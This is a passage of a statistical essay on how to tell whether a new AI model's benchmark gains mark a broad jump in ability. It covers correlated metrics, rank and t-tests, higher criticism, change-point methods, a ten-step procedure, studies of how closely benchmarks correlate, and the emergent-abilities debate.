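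In practice, metrics correlate more strongly within a domain than across domains. Suppose the 200 metrics fall into ten domains of 20, with a correlation of 0.4 within a domain and 0.05 between domains. Each metric then has a correlation of 0.4 with 19 others and 0.05 with the remaining 180, so the variance of the average is (1 + 19 × 0.4 + 180 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.088. The effective number of independent metrics is about 11, compared with 18 if every pair had a correlation of 0.05.

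The simple average assumes that all loadings are similar. If an analyst knows that some metrics respond much more strongly to the common factor than others, a weighted average is more sensitive. The analyst should estimate the weights from earlier releases, because weights fitted to the new release would give more weight to whichever metrics happened to jump.

### One release is one observation

More metrics give a more precise measurement of F, the common factor, at one release, but only more releases can establish how large F usually is. If the metrics have a correlation of 0.3, F accounts for 99% of the variance in the average of 200 metrics. That average measures F almost perfectly, but we would still be uncertain whether the newest F is unusual.

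A rank test can check, with few assumptions, whether an AI release's average surprise across metrics is unusually large. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) describes the test's use in disease surveillance, where researchers compare a region's case count with past counts. If d of the T past counts were larger than the new one, the p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1). For AI, each release's average surprise replaces the case count. If the newest of nine releases has the largest average, then d = 0 and T = 8, so the p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11.

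The p-value would be the same with 2,000 metrics per release or an average surprise of 10. If all nine releases are ordinary and interchangeable, the newest will rank highest one time in nine. To reach a p-value of 0.05, the newest release has to rank above 19 earlier ones. To reach 0.01, it has to rank above 99, which would take more than 16 years at six major releases a year.

Some analysts will prefer a test that accounts for the size of the move. Suppose the average surprises at eight earlier releases were 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, −0.2, 0.0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, and the new release has an average of 0.9. The earlier averages have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.283. The standard error for predicting a ninth value is 0.283 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.30, so the new average is 3.0 standard errors above the earlier mean. With 7 degrees of freedom, the t-distribution gives a one-sided p-value of 0.01.

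The rank test gives a p-value of 0.11 for the same data. The whole difference comes from the assumption that ordinary common moves follow a normal distribution, and eight releases are too few to check it. If a new training method occasionally lifts everything at once, large values of F occur more often than a normal distribution implies, and 0.01 is too small. Reporting both p-values shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

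Adding models to the comparison helps less when the models are related. Models that one company releases a few weeks apart share data and training methods, so their unexpected results are unlikely to be independent.

Waiting for the next release can help more. If the two newest of ten releases have the two largest average surprises, the p-value is 1/45, or about 0.02, because there are 45 equally likely pairs. This works only if progress has sped up. When analysts refit the trend after each release, the new trend absorbs a one-off gain, and the next release may show no surprise.

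### Few large shifts, or many small ones

Several tests combine many p-values or surprises into a single result. They differ in whether they respond best to a few large shifts or to many small ones.

The simplest test uses only the largest surprise. It is equivalent to the Bonferroni correction and works well when a few metrics have moved a long way. In the broad release, the largest of the 200 surprises averages 3.2, slightly below the cut-off of 3.5, so the test misses the shift about three times in four.

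Adding up the surprises is equivalent to averaging them and is most sensitive when every metric moves a little in the same direction. Squaring the surprises before adding them stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but gives most of the weight to the metrics that moved furthest. With 200 independent metrics, the sum of squares averages 200 by chance, with a standard deviation of 20. The broad release adds 200 × 0.5² = 50, or 2.5 standard deviations, while the coding release adds 20 × 5² = 500, or 25 standard deviations.

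Higher criticism was designed for the difficult middle range, where a small share of metrics has moved, but none of them far enough to stand out. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea to his students in 1976 with a story, which Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the excess as

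HC = (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)/N)

where α is the significance level and N the number of tests. The psychologist's result is about −0.4. Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more would show that the tests as a whole contained something real.

Donoho and Jin calculate this quantity at every level from near zero to an upper limit, often 0.5, and use the highest value. Searching across levels is useful because a single level chosen in advance would favour one kind of release or the other, as the two invented releases show. At the 1% level, the coding release scores 14 and the broad release 3.4. At the 25% level, where chance would produce 50 metrics above the cut-off, the coding release has 65 and the broad release 86, which gives scores of about 2.4 and 5.9.

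The test needs a higher cut-off than Tukey's 2 because it takes the highest of many values. It also tends to react too strongly to the one or two smallest p-values. In Donoho and Jin's 100,000 simulations with 1,000 independent tests, the statistic exceeded 10.08 by chance 1% of the time. If it ignores p-values below 1/N, the 1% cut-off falls to 3.95, and the 5% cut-off is 3.17. These cut-offs change little with the number of tests.

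Higher criticism can have a considerable advantage over the largest-surprise test when there are enough tests. In one simulation, Donoho and Jin drew a million values and shifted 1,000 of them upward by about 2 standard deviations. The largest of a million unshifted values is usually close to 5 standard deviations above the mean, so the shifted ones rarely stand out. Higher criticism still separated the datasets with shifted values from those without quite clearly.

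A weak shift is easiest to detect by counting values about twice as far out as the shift itself. In the simulation, around 20,700 of a million ordinary values exceed 2.04, the size of the shift, and the shifted group adds only about 480, or 3.4 standard deviations of the count. Beyond 4.08, chance produces about 22 values and the shifted group adds about 21, or 4.4 standard deviations. The excess is easier to detect there because ordinary values become rare faster than shifted ones.

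With 200 metrics, this theory is only a rough guide. It covers cases where the number of shifted metrics is below about the square root of the total, here about 14. Donoho and Jin note that the number of tests required can become enormous close to the limit of what is detectable. They also show that Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails when so few metrics shift as the number of tests grows.

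The table compares the tests on the two invented releases, assuming independent noise. The values are what each test would typically produce.

| Statistic | Coding release | Broad release | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest surprise | 6.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Average surprise, in standard deviations | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Sum of squares, in standard deviations above its usual value | 25 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
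| Higher criticism | about 15 | about 6 | about 3.2 |
| Average outside coding, in standard deviations | 0 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

The first four tests all detect the coding release, so they show that something has moved but not that the shift is broad. Only the test in the last row separates the releases, because it uses the domain labels.

### How these tests go wrong on benchmarks

The cut-offs in the table are valid only if the noise is independent. Donoho and Jin cite work by Hall and Jin showing that higher criticism can perform poorly under strong correlation. They also cite a modified version that uses a known correlation pattern. If the noise on different benchmarks has a correlation of 0.3, nearly one ordinary release in five has a common factor of at least 0.5. Its higher criticism score would often be close to 6, far above a cut-off of 3.2, although nothing unusual has happened.

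Shuffling the data is a common way to get a p-value without such assumptions, but the choice of what to shuffle matters. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia. Simulated noise gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they shuffled the patients' values separately for each gene, the p-value was about 0.01, around 200 times larger.

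Shuffling each gene separately also breaks any link between genes. Shuffling each benchmark's scores separately would destroy the common factor, and every ordinary shared move would look significant. An analyst has to shuffle whole releases, keeping each release's scores together. With nine releases, there are only nine ways to choose the newest, so the smallest possible p-value is again 1/9.

A third error is to centre the surprises by subtracting their average from each one. Donoho and Jin centred the scores in the gene data and divided them by their spread, because the spread of such data often differs from what theory predicts. In the broad release, centring would remove the 0.5 shift and leave 200 metrics that looked ordinary. The coding metrics would still stand out.

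### Searching for a date across many metrics

The tests so far are for cases where the analyst has a particular release in mind. If the date is unknown, the analyst needs a change-point test, which looks for a date when the average level of one or more series shifts. The analyst can run it on the surprises, since a lasting acceleration produces a run of positive surprises until the trends adjust to the faster pace.

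*Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection* (Liu, Gao and Samworth, 2019) derives how large a change across many series must be before any test can detect it. The paper's test compares the first t observations of each series with the last t, scales the difference to a variance of 1, and squares it. To detect a change in many series, the test adds up all the squares. To detect a change in only a few, it first discards every series whose difference is below a threshold, so that noise in the unchanged series does not hide the change.

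The best strategy changes when the number of shifted metrics reaches roughly √(p × log log 8n), where p is the number of metrics and n the number of releases. For 200 metrics and nine releases, that is about 17, although the theory determines this number only up to a constant factor. If five metrics had shifted, the threshold applied to each metric would be about 3.7. Since analysts rarely know how many metrics have shifted, Liu and colleagues also give a version that tries several possible numbers (here 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 200) and uses the strongest result.

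By this standard, the coding release counts as a change in many metrics, because it shifted 20 of them. Statisticians call such a change "dense" whether or not the metrics are related, so a dense change can still be a narrow jump.

The formula also shows why it helps to wait for more releases after a possible change. The strength of the evidence is proportional to t₀(n − t₀)/n, where n is the total number of observations and t₀ is the number before the change. With eight releases before the change and one after it, this is 8 × 1 / 9 = 0.89, and a longer earlier record could never raise it above 1. With four releases after the change, it is 8 × 4 / 12 = 2.67, three times as much.

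Liu and colleagues found that equal correlation between all the series can make a change either easier or harder to detect, depending on how many series shift. In the factor model, an analyst can work out F from the other domains and subtract it from the coding surprises. This removes the shared noise and makes a coding jump easier to see. At a correlation of 0.3, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 forecast errors, so a jump of five forecast errors equals about six of the remaining standard deviations. This does not work for a broad jump, because subtracting F removes the jump itself.

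Another approach is to combine the series into one before looking for the date of a change. *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (2016) does this using a weighted sum with weights chosen from the data. The average surprise is also a weighted sum, but with equal weights. Data-driven weights help find a change in a few metrics, which makes them a poor choice for measuring breadth.

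*Simultaneous multiple change-point and factor analysis for high-dimensional time series* (Barigozzi, Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2016) uses a factor model to identify where a change came from. It splits the series into a common part and parts specific to each series, then searches each for change-points separately. In simulations, this split made it easier to detect changes that occurred in only the common part or only the specific parts. The method looks for changes in how much the series vary and how they move together, so it would need adapting to detect a rise in scores. It also needs many more observations than benchmarks provide.

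Barigozzi and colleagues found in simulations that when the series-specific parts changed a lot, their method also detected a change in the common part. This problem, which they call "spillover", matters for AI metrics. They consider it natural, because a change large enough to affect many series acts like a common factor, wherever it started.

The coding release also raises the average surprise by 0.5, although the common factor F did not move. An analyst who treats that average as F will mistake a coding improvement for a general one. Measuring F for each domain from the metrics outside that domain avoids this.

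### Checks by domain, placebo dates and metrics named in advance

For the domain check, the analyst averages the surprises within each domain and then averages the domain results, so that a domain with many benchmarks doesn't dominate. Suppose 80 of the 200 metrics test coding, and they all shift by 2 while nothing else moves. The simple average rises by 0.8, while the average across ten equally weighted domains rises by 0.2.

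Composite indices can also count the same evidence twice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a single capability score for each model to its results on many benchmarks. It notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any data.

The analyst then recalculates the average with each domain left out in turn. Leaving out coding lowers the coding release's average from 0.5 to about zero, while the broad release's average stays at 0.5 whichever domain is left out. The lowest of these averages is the most cautious measure of how broad the shift was, but it is only as reliable as the domain labels. If a developer trains on tasks that combine code, mathematics and data analysis, scores in these three nominally separate domains may rise for the same reason, and leaving out one domain at a time won't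 reveal it.

Counting how many domains rose is a weaker check. If ten domains were independent, all ten would be above trend by chance in about one release in 1,000. But if each domain has 20 metrics, with a correlation of 0.3 between metrics in different domains and 0.4 between metrics in the same domain, all ten domain averages will be above trend in roughly one ordinary release in six. A rise across all domains therefore indicates a broad jump only if it is also large compared with earlier shared moves.

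A placebo date is a date when no one claims a jump happened. The analyst runs the whole procedure on each earlier release as if it were the newest. The results show how often the procedure finds a "broad jump" where there probably was none.

Placebo dates can also show that the trend is poorly fitted. If the average surprise at eight placebo releases is +0.3 rather than about zero, the forecasts tend to be too low, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a steepening curve. An average surprise of 0.5 at the newest release would then be only 0.2 above the placebo average. The analyst should change the scale or shape of the trend before testing the new release, because a later change could be chosen to produce the desired result.

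Another way to test a claimed change of trend is to remove the newest models and see whether the break remains. Jaffe and Sherburn varied the analysis behind their research-taste benchmark. When they left out the two newest models, the test statistic exceeded its 5% cut-off in 82% of resamplings, compared with at least 91% under every other variation. The break in their data therefore depends somewhat, but not entirely, on those two models.

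Naming the metrics in advance prevents the analyst or the developer from picking the ones that rose. The list can be short and still keep most of the information if it covers many domains. With the earlier correlations of 0.4 within domains and 0.05 between them, 200 metrics in ten domains have an effective number of about 11. Twenty metrics, two from each domain, have an effective number of 8.7, about three-quarters as much, while 20 metrics from a single domain have an effective number of only 2.3. A short list is also much easier to run on every model under the same conditions.

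### A procedure

The steps below assume at least eight earlier releases with usable forecasts. Each forecast needs several earlier scores, so the record usually has to include 13 or more models.

1. Before the release, publish a list of metrics, with two to five per domain and as many unrelated domains as possible. Leave out metrics whose scores are already close to the maximum. For each metric, write down the scale, the shape of the trend and the domain.

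2. Test each metric's trend on its past scores to get its forecast error and its surprise at every earlier release.

3. Check that the earlier surprises average about zero. If they do not, change the trend or scale now, and repeat step 2.

4. When the new model arrives, run every metric on the list and calculate the surprises. Publish all of them, including metrics that could not be run and the reason.

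5. Average the surprises within each domain, then average the domain results. Do the same for each earlier release, so that there is one number per release.

6. Compare the new number with the earlier ones, using both the rank test and the t-test. In the example above, with an average of 0.9 after eight ordinary releases, these give p-values of 0.11 and 0.01. Report both.

7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with each domain left out in turn, and report the weakest result. If the shift disappears when one domain is missing, it was a narrow jump in that domain.

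8. Test individual metrics with Holm's procedure, or with Benjamini–Hochberg if a few false leads are acceptable. If step 6 found nothing, a metric that passes is a candidate for a narrow jump. To search for several weak shifts, add higher criticism, with cut-offs from simulations that keep the metrics correlated.

9. Run the new model again on any metric that had a large effect on the result, and repeat the analysis with one reasonable alternative scale. If the conclusion changes, report both versions.

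10. Keep the same list for the next release. If that release also has an unusually high average, so that the two newest are the highest of ten, the rank test's p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.02.

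## How closely AI benchmarks move together

Treating jumps on many benchmarks as separate pieces of evidence assumes that the benchmarks are only weakly correlated. This assumption matters because even weak correlations between surprises sharply reduce the effective number of metrics. Studies have usually found strong correlations between benchmarks, but they correlated the scores themselves, and surprises may behave differently.

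### Correlations between scores

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks (17 according to its summary) rank the same models. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated a rank correlation for each pair, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.73 overall. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the first two figures, evidently by mistake.) If surprises on different benchmarks also had a correlation of 0.68, even an unlimited number of metrics would count as no more than about 1.5 independent ones (1/0.68).

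Epoch warns that its estimates rest on few observations, since it required each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The range of model release dates also affects the correlations. One metric, the task-length estimates from the evaluation organisation METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

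Missing scores probably don't explain the high correlations, because they also appear in complete data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models with the same harness. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools, and these correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

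Category labels are also a poor guide to which benchmarks are related. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their analysis. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each model would get right on a pair of benchmarks, giving the model either one ability score for both or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved the predictions slightly more for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark.

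Scoring format often mattered more than subject. Benchmarks that use another language model to grade free-text answers mostly clustered together, whatever they were meant to measure. In a regression across all benchmark pairs in three of the categories, the coefficient for a shared format was about twice that for a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). Two metrics from different domains can therefore jump together because a model has become better at satisfying the same kind of grader, and leaving out one domain at a time would not detect this.

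Desai and colleagues found much weaker correlations among safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that ranked high on one kind of test tended to rank low on the other. These benchmarks mostly measure how a developer wants its model to behave, so a change in refusals is poor evidence of a change in ability. Their weak correlations would otherwise make them ideal for detecting a broad jump.

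### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a table of scores with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component captures the most variation between models, and each later one captures the most of what remains. If benchmarks were unrelated, no component would capture much more variation than the others.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article by Greg Burnham, applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of 39 benchmarks. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. He filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are.

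The first component captured about half the variance, and all the weights Burnham lists are positive. They range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that scores high on this component therefore tends to do well across the benchmarks. In a large set of benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance roughly equals the average correlation between benchmarks, so half the variance suggests a correlation of around 0.5. That is lower than in Epoch's study of pairs, which used fewer benchmarks with denser data.

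PCA always produces as many components as there are benchmarks (or models, if those are fewer), so an analyst needs a rule for which ones to keep. Burnham used parallel analysis, which runs the same calculation on a table of random numbers of the same shape. Even random data has a largest component, because of chance correlations, so the analyst keeps a real component only if it is larger than the random component of the same rank. In Zhu's data, the first of the 12 components had a size of 9.53, measured in units of one benchmark's variance. That was far above 1.79, the size that random data exceeded only 5% of the time. The second had a size of 0.91, below the random level of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

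The second component in Burnham's data was borderline. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and other agentic tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so he called it "Claudiness". This pattern matches Anthropic's known focus on agents that write code. A new Claude model could therefore jump on several agentic benchmarks at once without an unusual change in general ability.

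Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all at once. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. A jump in thirty domains would be broad in either world, but in the contingent world it would be weak evidence of progress on tasks that no developer had trained for.

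### How many dimensions a benchmark has

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, looked for the number of independent signals within benchmarks, using a measure they call effective dimensionality. They arranged results in a table of tasks by models and subtracted each task's average pass rate, which removes differences in difficulty. They then split the remaining variation into components. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the components, then

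effective dimensionality = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

The result is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and K if K components share it equally. Components with 75%, 15% and 10% of the variance give 1 / (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), or about 1.7.

Sha and Zhao applied the measure to 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. Most values fell between 1.2 and 29, and one variant of BigCodeBench reached 33.

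| Benchmark | What it covers | Rows in the table | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Practical coding | 1,140 tasks | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 500 tasks | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 subjects | 12,257 questions | 6.8 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 20 kinds of call to software tools | 1,000 tasks | 1.5 |
| GAIA | Tasks for general assistants | 3 groups of tasks | 1.2 |

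These values are upper bounds on the number of separate abilities, because pass-or-fail results inflate them. Only about eight of BigCodeBench's components were larger than in shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first one or two components reappeared reliably. GAIA's value is low because its table has only three rows, so the result could not exceed 3.

Effective dimensionality is also larger than the effective number of metrics, which is the quantity that matters for a broad jump. If N metrics have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the effective dimensionality is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²), while the effective number of metrics is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). For 200 metrics with a correlation of 0.3, that gives 10.6 dimensions but only 3.3 effective metrics. The two differ because the many small components add to the effective dimensionality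 but mostly cancel out when the metrics are averaged, leaving the shared component.

Sha and Zhao found very little independent information across whole benchmarks. They analysed the six scores listed for each of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Two of the six benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro hardly changed the effective dimensionality, whereas removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, lowered it by 0.3.

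### Why MATH and MuSR changed sign

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. On the leaderboard, MATH consists of competition math problems, and MuSR tests reasoning over long stories. Their rank correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188.

*BenchScope*'s introduction attributes the difference between the full set and the subset to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so a population with a wide range of sizes produces a positive correlation. At least 161 of the 188 models had 14 billion parameters or more, so size varied much less among them. But size is only part of the explanation. When Sha and Zhao held it constant, the correlation in the full set fell to +0.32, and the correlation in the subset barely moved, from −0.635 to −0.625.

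Much of the rest is probably due to how the 188 models were selected. The subset includes only models with public scores on every subtask, which favours well-known models. Suppose five models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on MATH and 20, 30, 60, 50 and 40 on MuSR. The correlation is +0.6 across all five, but −1 among the three with the highest combined scores. If models become well known by being good at something, those that are bad at both are left out, and the rest appear to trade one skill for the other. Differences in training could have the same effect, and Sha and Zhao did not test which was responsible.

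Correlations from a leaderboard full of small and old models may not hold when a new release is compared only with the best earlier models, because those are also a selected group. Sha and Zhao ranked the 4,576 models by overall score and measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways the models' scores differ, in a window of 500 models that they moved up the list. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

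### The dispute over the number of factors

Factor analysis is similar to PCA but separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied it to 591 models and 12 tests. They found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, but a model with only one factor fitted the data poorly, and they added a weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing, though other researchers often cite them for the view that there is only one. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor that explained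 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors.

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that has more variance than a single benchmark, while parallel analysis compares each component with its counterpart in random data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed nine models on six benchmarks and found a second component with 1.49 times the variance of a single benchmark. Kaiser's rule would keep it, but parallel analysis rejects it because the counterpart in random data exceeded 1.92 in 5% of trials.

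The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks on 18 predefined abilities, objects to factor analysis because it detects only abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If almost all of them have an ability, or almost none do, scores vary too little for a factor to appear. This doesn't matter much for humans, because the structure of their abilities is fairly stable, but the population of AI models changes every year. The team also argues that researchers have used too narrow a range of tests, and notes that Burnham's were mostly reasoning and mathematics. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since José Hernández-Orallo worked on both the three-factor study and the paper that introduced ADeLe.

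The team also argues, less convincingly, that language models cannot have only one to three abilities and also be jagged. But factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how one model's performance differs between tasks. If every model were a version of Gans's bridge with the same uneven pattern of spans, and models differed only in how many pylons they had, one factor would explain all the differences between them, even though every model would be jagged.

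The objection about missing abilities is serious when looking for jumps, because an ability that no earlier model had could produce the most striking one. Past correlations cannot show which metrics such an ability would move.

Knowing the exact number of factors would matter less than it seems, because the factors are correlated with one another. The table gives the effective number of metrics if 200 metrics were divided equally among the factors and surprises had a correlation of 0.75 within each factor. In the last column, the factors have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, close to what Zhu found for two of the three pairs when he extracted three factors.

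| Number of factors | Effective number if factors are unrelated | Effective number if factors correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Because the eight factors are correlated, a jump on metrics from all of them provides fewer than two independent pieces of evidence for a broad jump. It would be much stronger evidence if the factors were unrelated. The smaller factors still carry some information. In Zhu's data, three factors explained 81% of the variance in scores on a held-out work benchmark, while the average of the other scores explained 77%. The three factors did better with linear methods, but the average did better with tree-based ones.

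### Strongly correlated scores, unrelated surprises

All of these estimates concern scores, which tend to rise together as models improve. In the invented example below, five successive models take two benchmarks, and the trend on each rises 10 points per model.

| Model | Benchmark A: trend | Score | Miss | Benchmark B: trend | Score | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 | +4 | 20 | 18 | −2 |
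| 2 | 40 | 38 | −2 | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| 3 | 50 | 46 | −4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| 5 | 70 | 74 | +4 | 60 | 62 | +2 |

Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.95. But the correlation between the misses is zero, and converting them into surprises would not change that. Knowing that model 5 beat the trend on benchmark A doesn't help us predict how it did against the trend on benchmark B. If it jumped on both, the two jumps would be separate pieces of evidence, even though the scores are highly correlated.

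None of the researchers discussed here has measured the correlation between surprises. Krakauer came closest. Using 19 models and five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then correlated the deviations from those lines across benchmarks. Removing these trends lowered the average correlation only from 0.82 to 0.71. The lowest remaining correlation was 0.47, between grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science, and the highest was 0.90, between grade-school mathematics and coding.

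The correlation of 0.71 probably overstates how closely surprises at the frontier move together. Krakauer fitted his lines to all the models, including weak ones. On his 0-to-100 scale of general ability, GPT-4 scores 58, while Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scores 0. GPT-4 is therefore well above the date trend on most benchmarks and Llama 2 well below it. This gap between two developers makes deviations from the trend strongly correlated across benchmarks, but surprises measured only at the frontier would leave it out. Krakauer also included later models when fitting his lines, and fitting a straight line to progress that curves on every benchmark leaves errors that move together.

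Other adjustments also leave much of the correlation in place. When Zhu removed the release-date trend, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to +33 percentage points. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) removed the effect of model size from the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Like Krakauer's study, both have the problem of comparing models of very different strength.

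The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer repeated his analysis within short periods, where the date trend has little effect. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers specialising. Seven models per period are too few to confirm that, and Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 in July 2026 suggests that scores still move closely together.

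Analysts can estimate the effective number of metrics from their own records. Since each surprise has a variance of 1, the effective number is 1 divided by the variance of the average surprise across ordinary releases. In the earlier example of eight ordinary releases, the averages had a variance of 0.08, which gives an effective number of 12.5. With only eight values, though, that estimate is very uncertain. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance runs from 0.035 to 0.33, so the effective number could be anywhere from 3 to 29. Only more releases would narrow that range much. The rank test and the t-test avoid this problem because neither needs a value for the correlation.

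## Scaling experiments: single tasks leap while averages rise smoothly

Major releases come only a few times a year, so a record of ordinary releases builds up slowly. Researchers can collect comparisons faster by training a family of models that differ mainly in size and giving them all the same tasks. These scaling studies are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on leaps in AI ability. The best-known ones date from 2022 and 2023 and used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date. The dispute they prompted, over whether leaps come from the models or from the scoring, continues.

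### BIG-bench and the claim of emergent abilities

Pretraining loss falls very predictably as models get larger. It is the average penalty a model receives for giving a low probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next in a text. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that smooth curves for this loss span more than seven orders of magnitude.

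Single tasks are less regular. BIG-bench, a suite published in 2022, contains more than 200 tasks that many outside researchers contributed, from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian. Its creators rated each task's curve on "linearity", which is high when scores respond smoothly to model size, and "breakthroughness", which is high when they leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give BIG-bench's measure of sudden improvement as

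± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the difference between the scores of two neighbouring model sizes. The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. Suppose five models of increasing size score 2, 12, 21, 31 and 40. The measure is 38 / 9.5 = 4. If they score 2, 3, 2, 4 and 40 instead, the typical step is much smaller and the measure is 24. It depends heavily on the weakest models, whose scores are mostly noise. If most of them score exactly zero, the formula divides by zero.

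Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The table counts the tasks in Wei and colleagues' published lists.

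| Pattern as models grew | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance up to some size, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
| Other, such as too noisy or unrelated to size | 40 | 19% |

More than half of the tasks in the first two rows leapt (67 of 125). The exact share depends on judgement, because two team members decided what counted as "near-random". They put a periodic table task in the smooth group, while Schaeffer and colleagues use it as an example of a published emergent ability.

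The leaps also came in clusters. Of the 67 tasks, 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM, a later Google family whose largest model used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. Those 42 tasks made up a fifth of BIG-bench and included tasks on metaphors, debugging and physics.

Part of this suddenness comes from the gaps between model sizes. The Gopher family, from Google's sister company DeepMind, had no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. A steady rise over that 40-fold gap would look like a leap.

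### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most leaps came from the scoring. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and the answer counts only if every step is right. The probability of a correct answer is then the step accuracy raised to the 30th power. The last column shows the same calculation for a three-step task.

| Step accuracy | Average wrong steps out of 30 | 30-step answers correct | 3-step answers correct |
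|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

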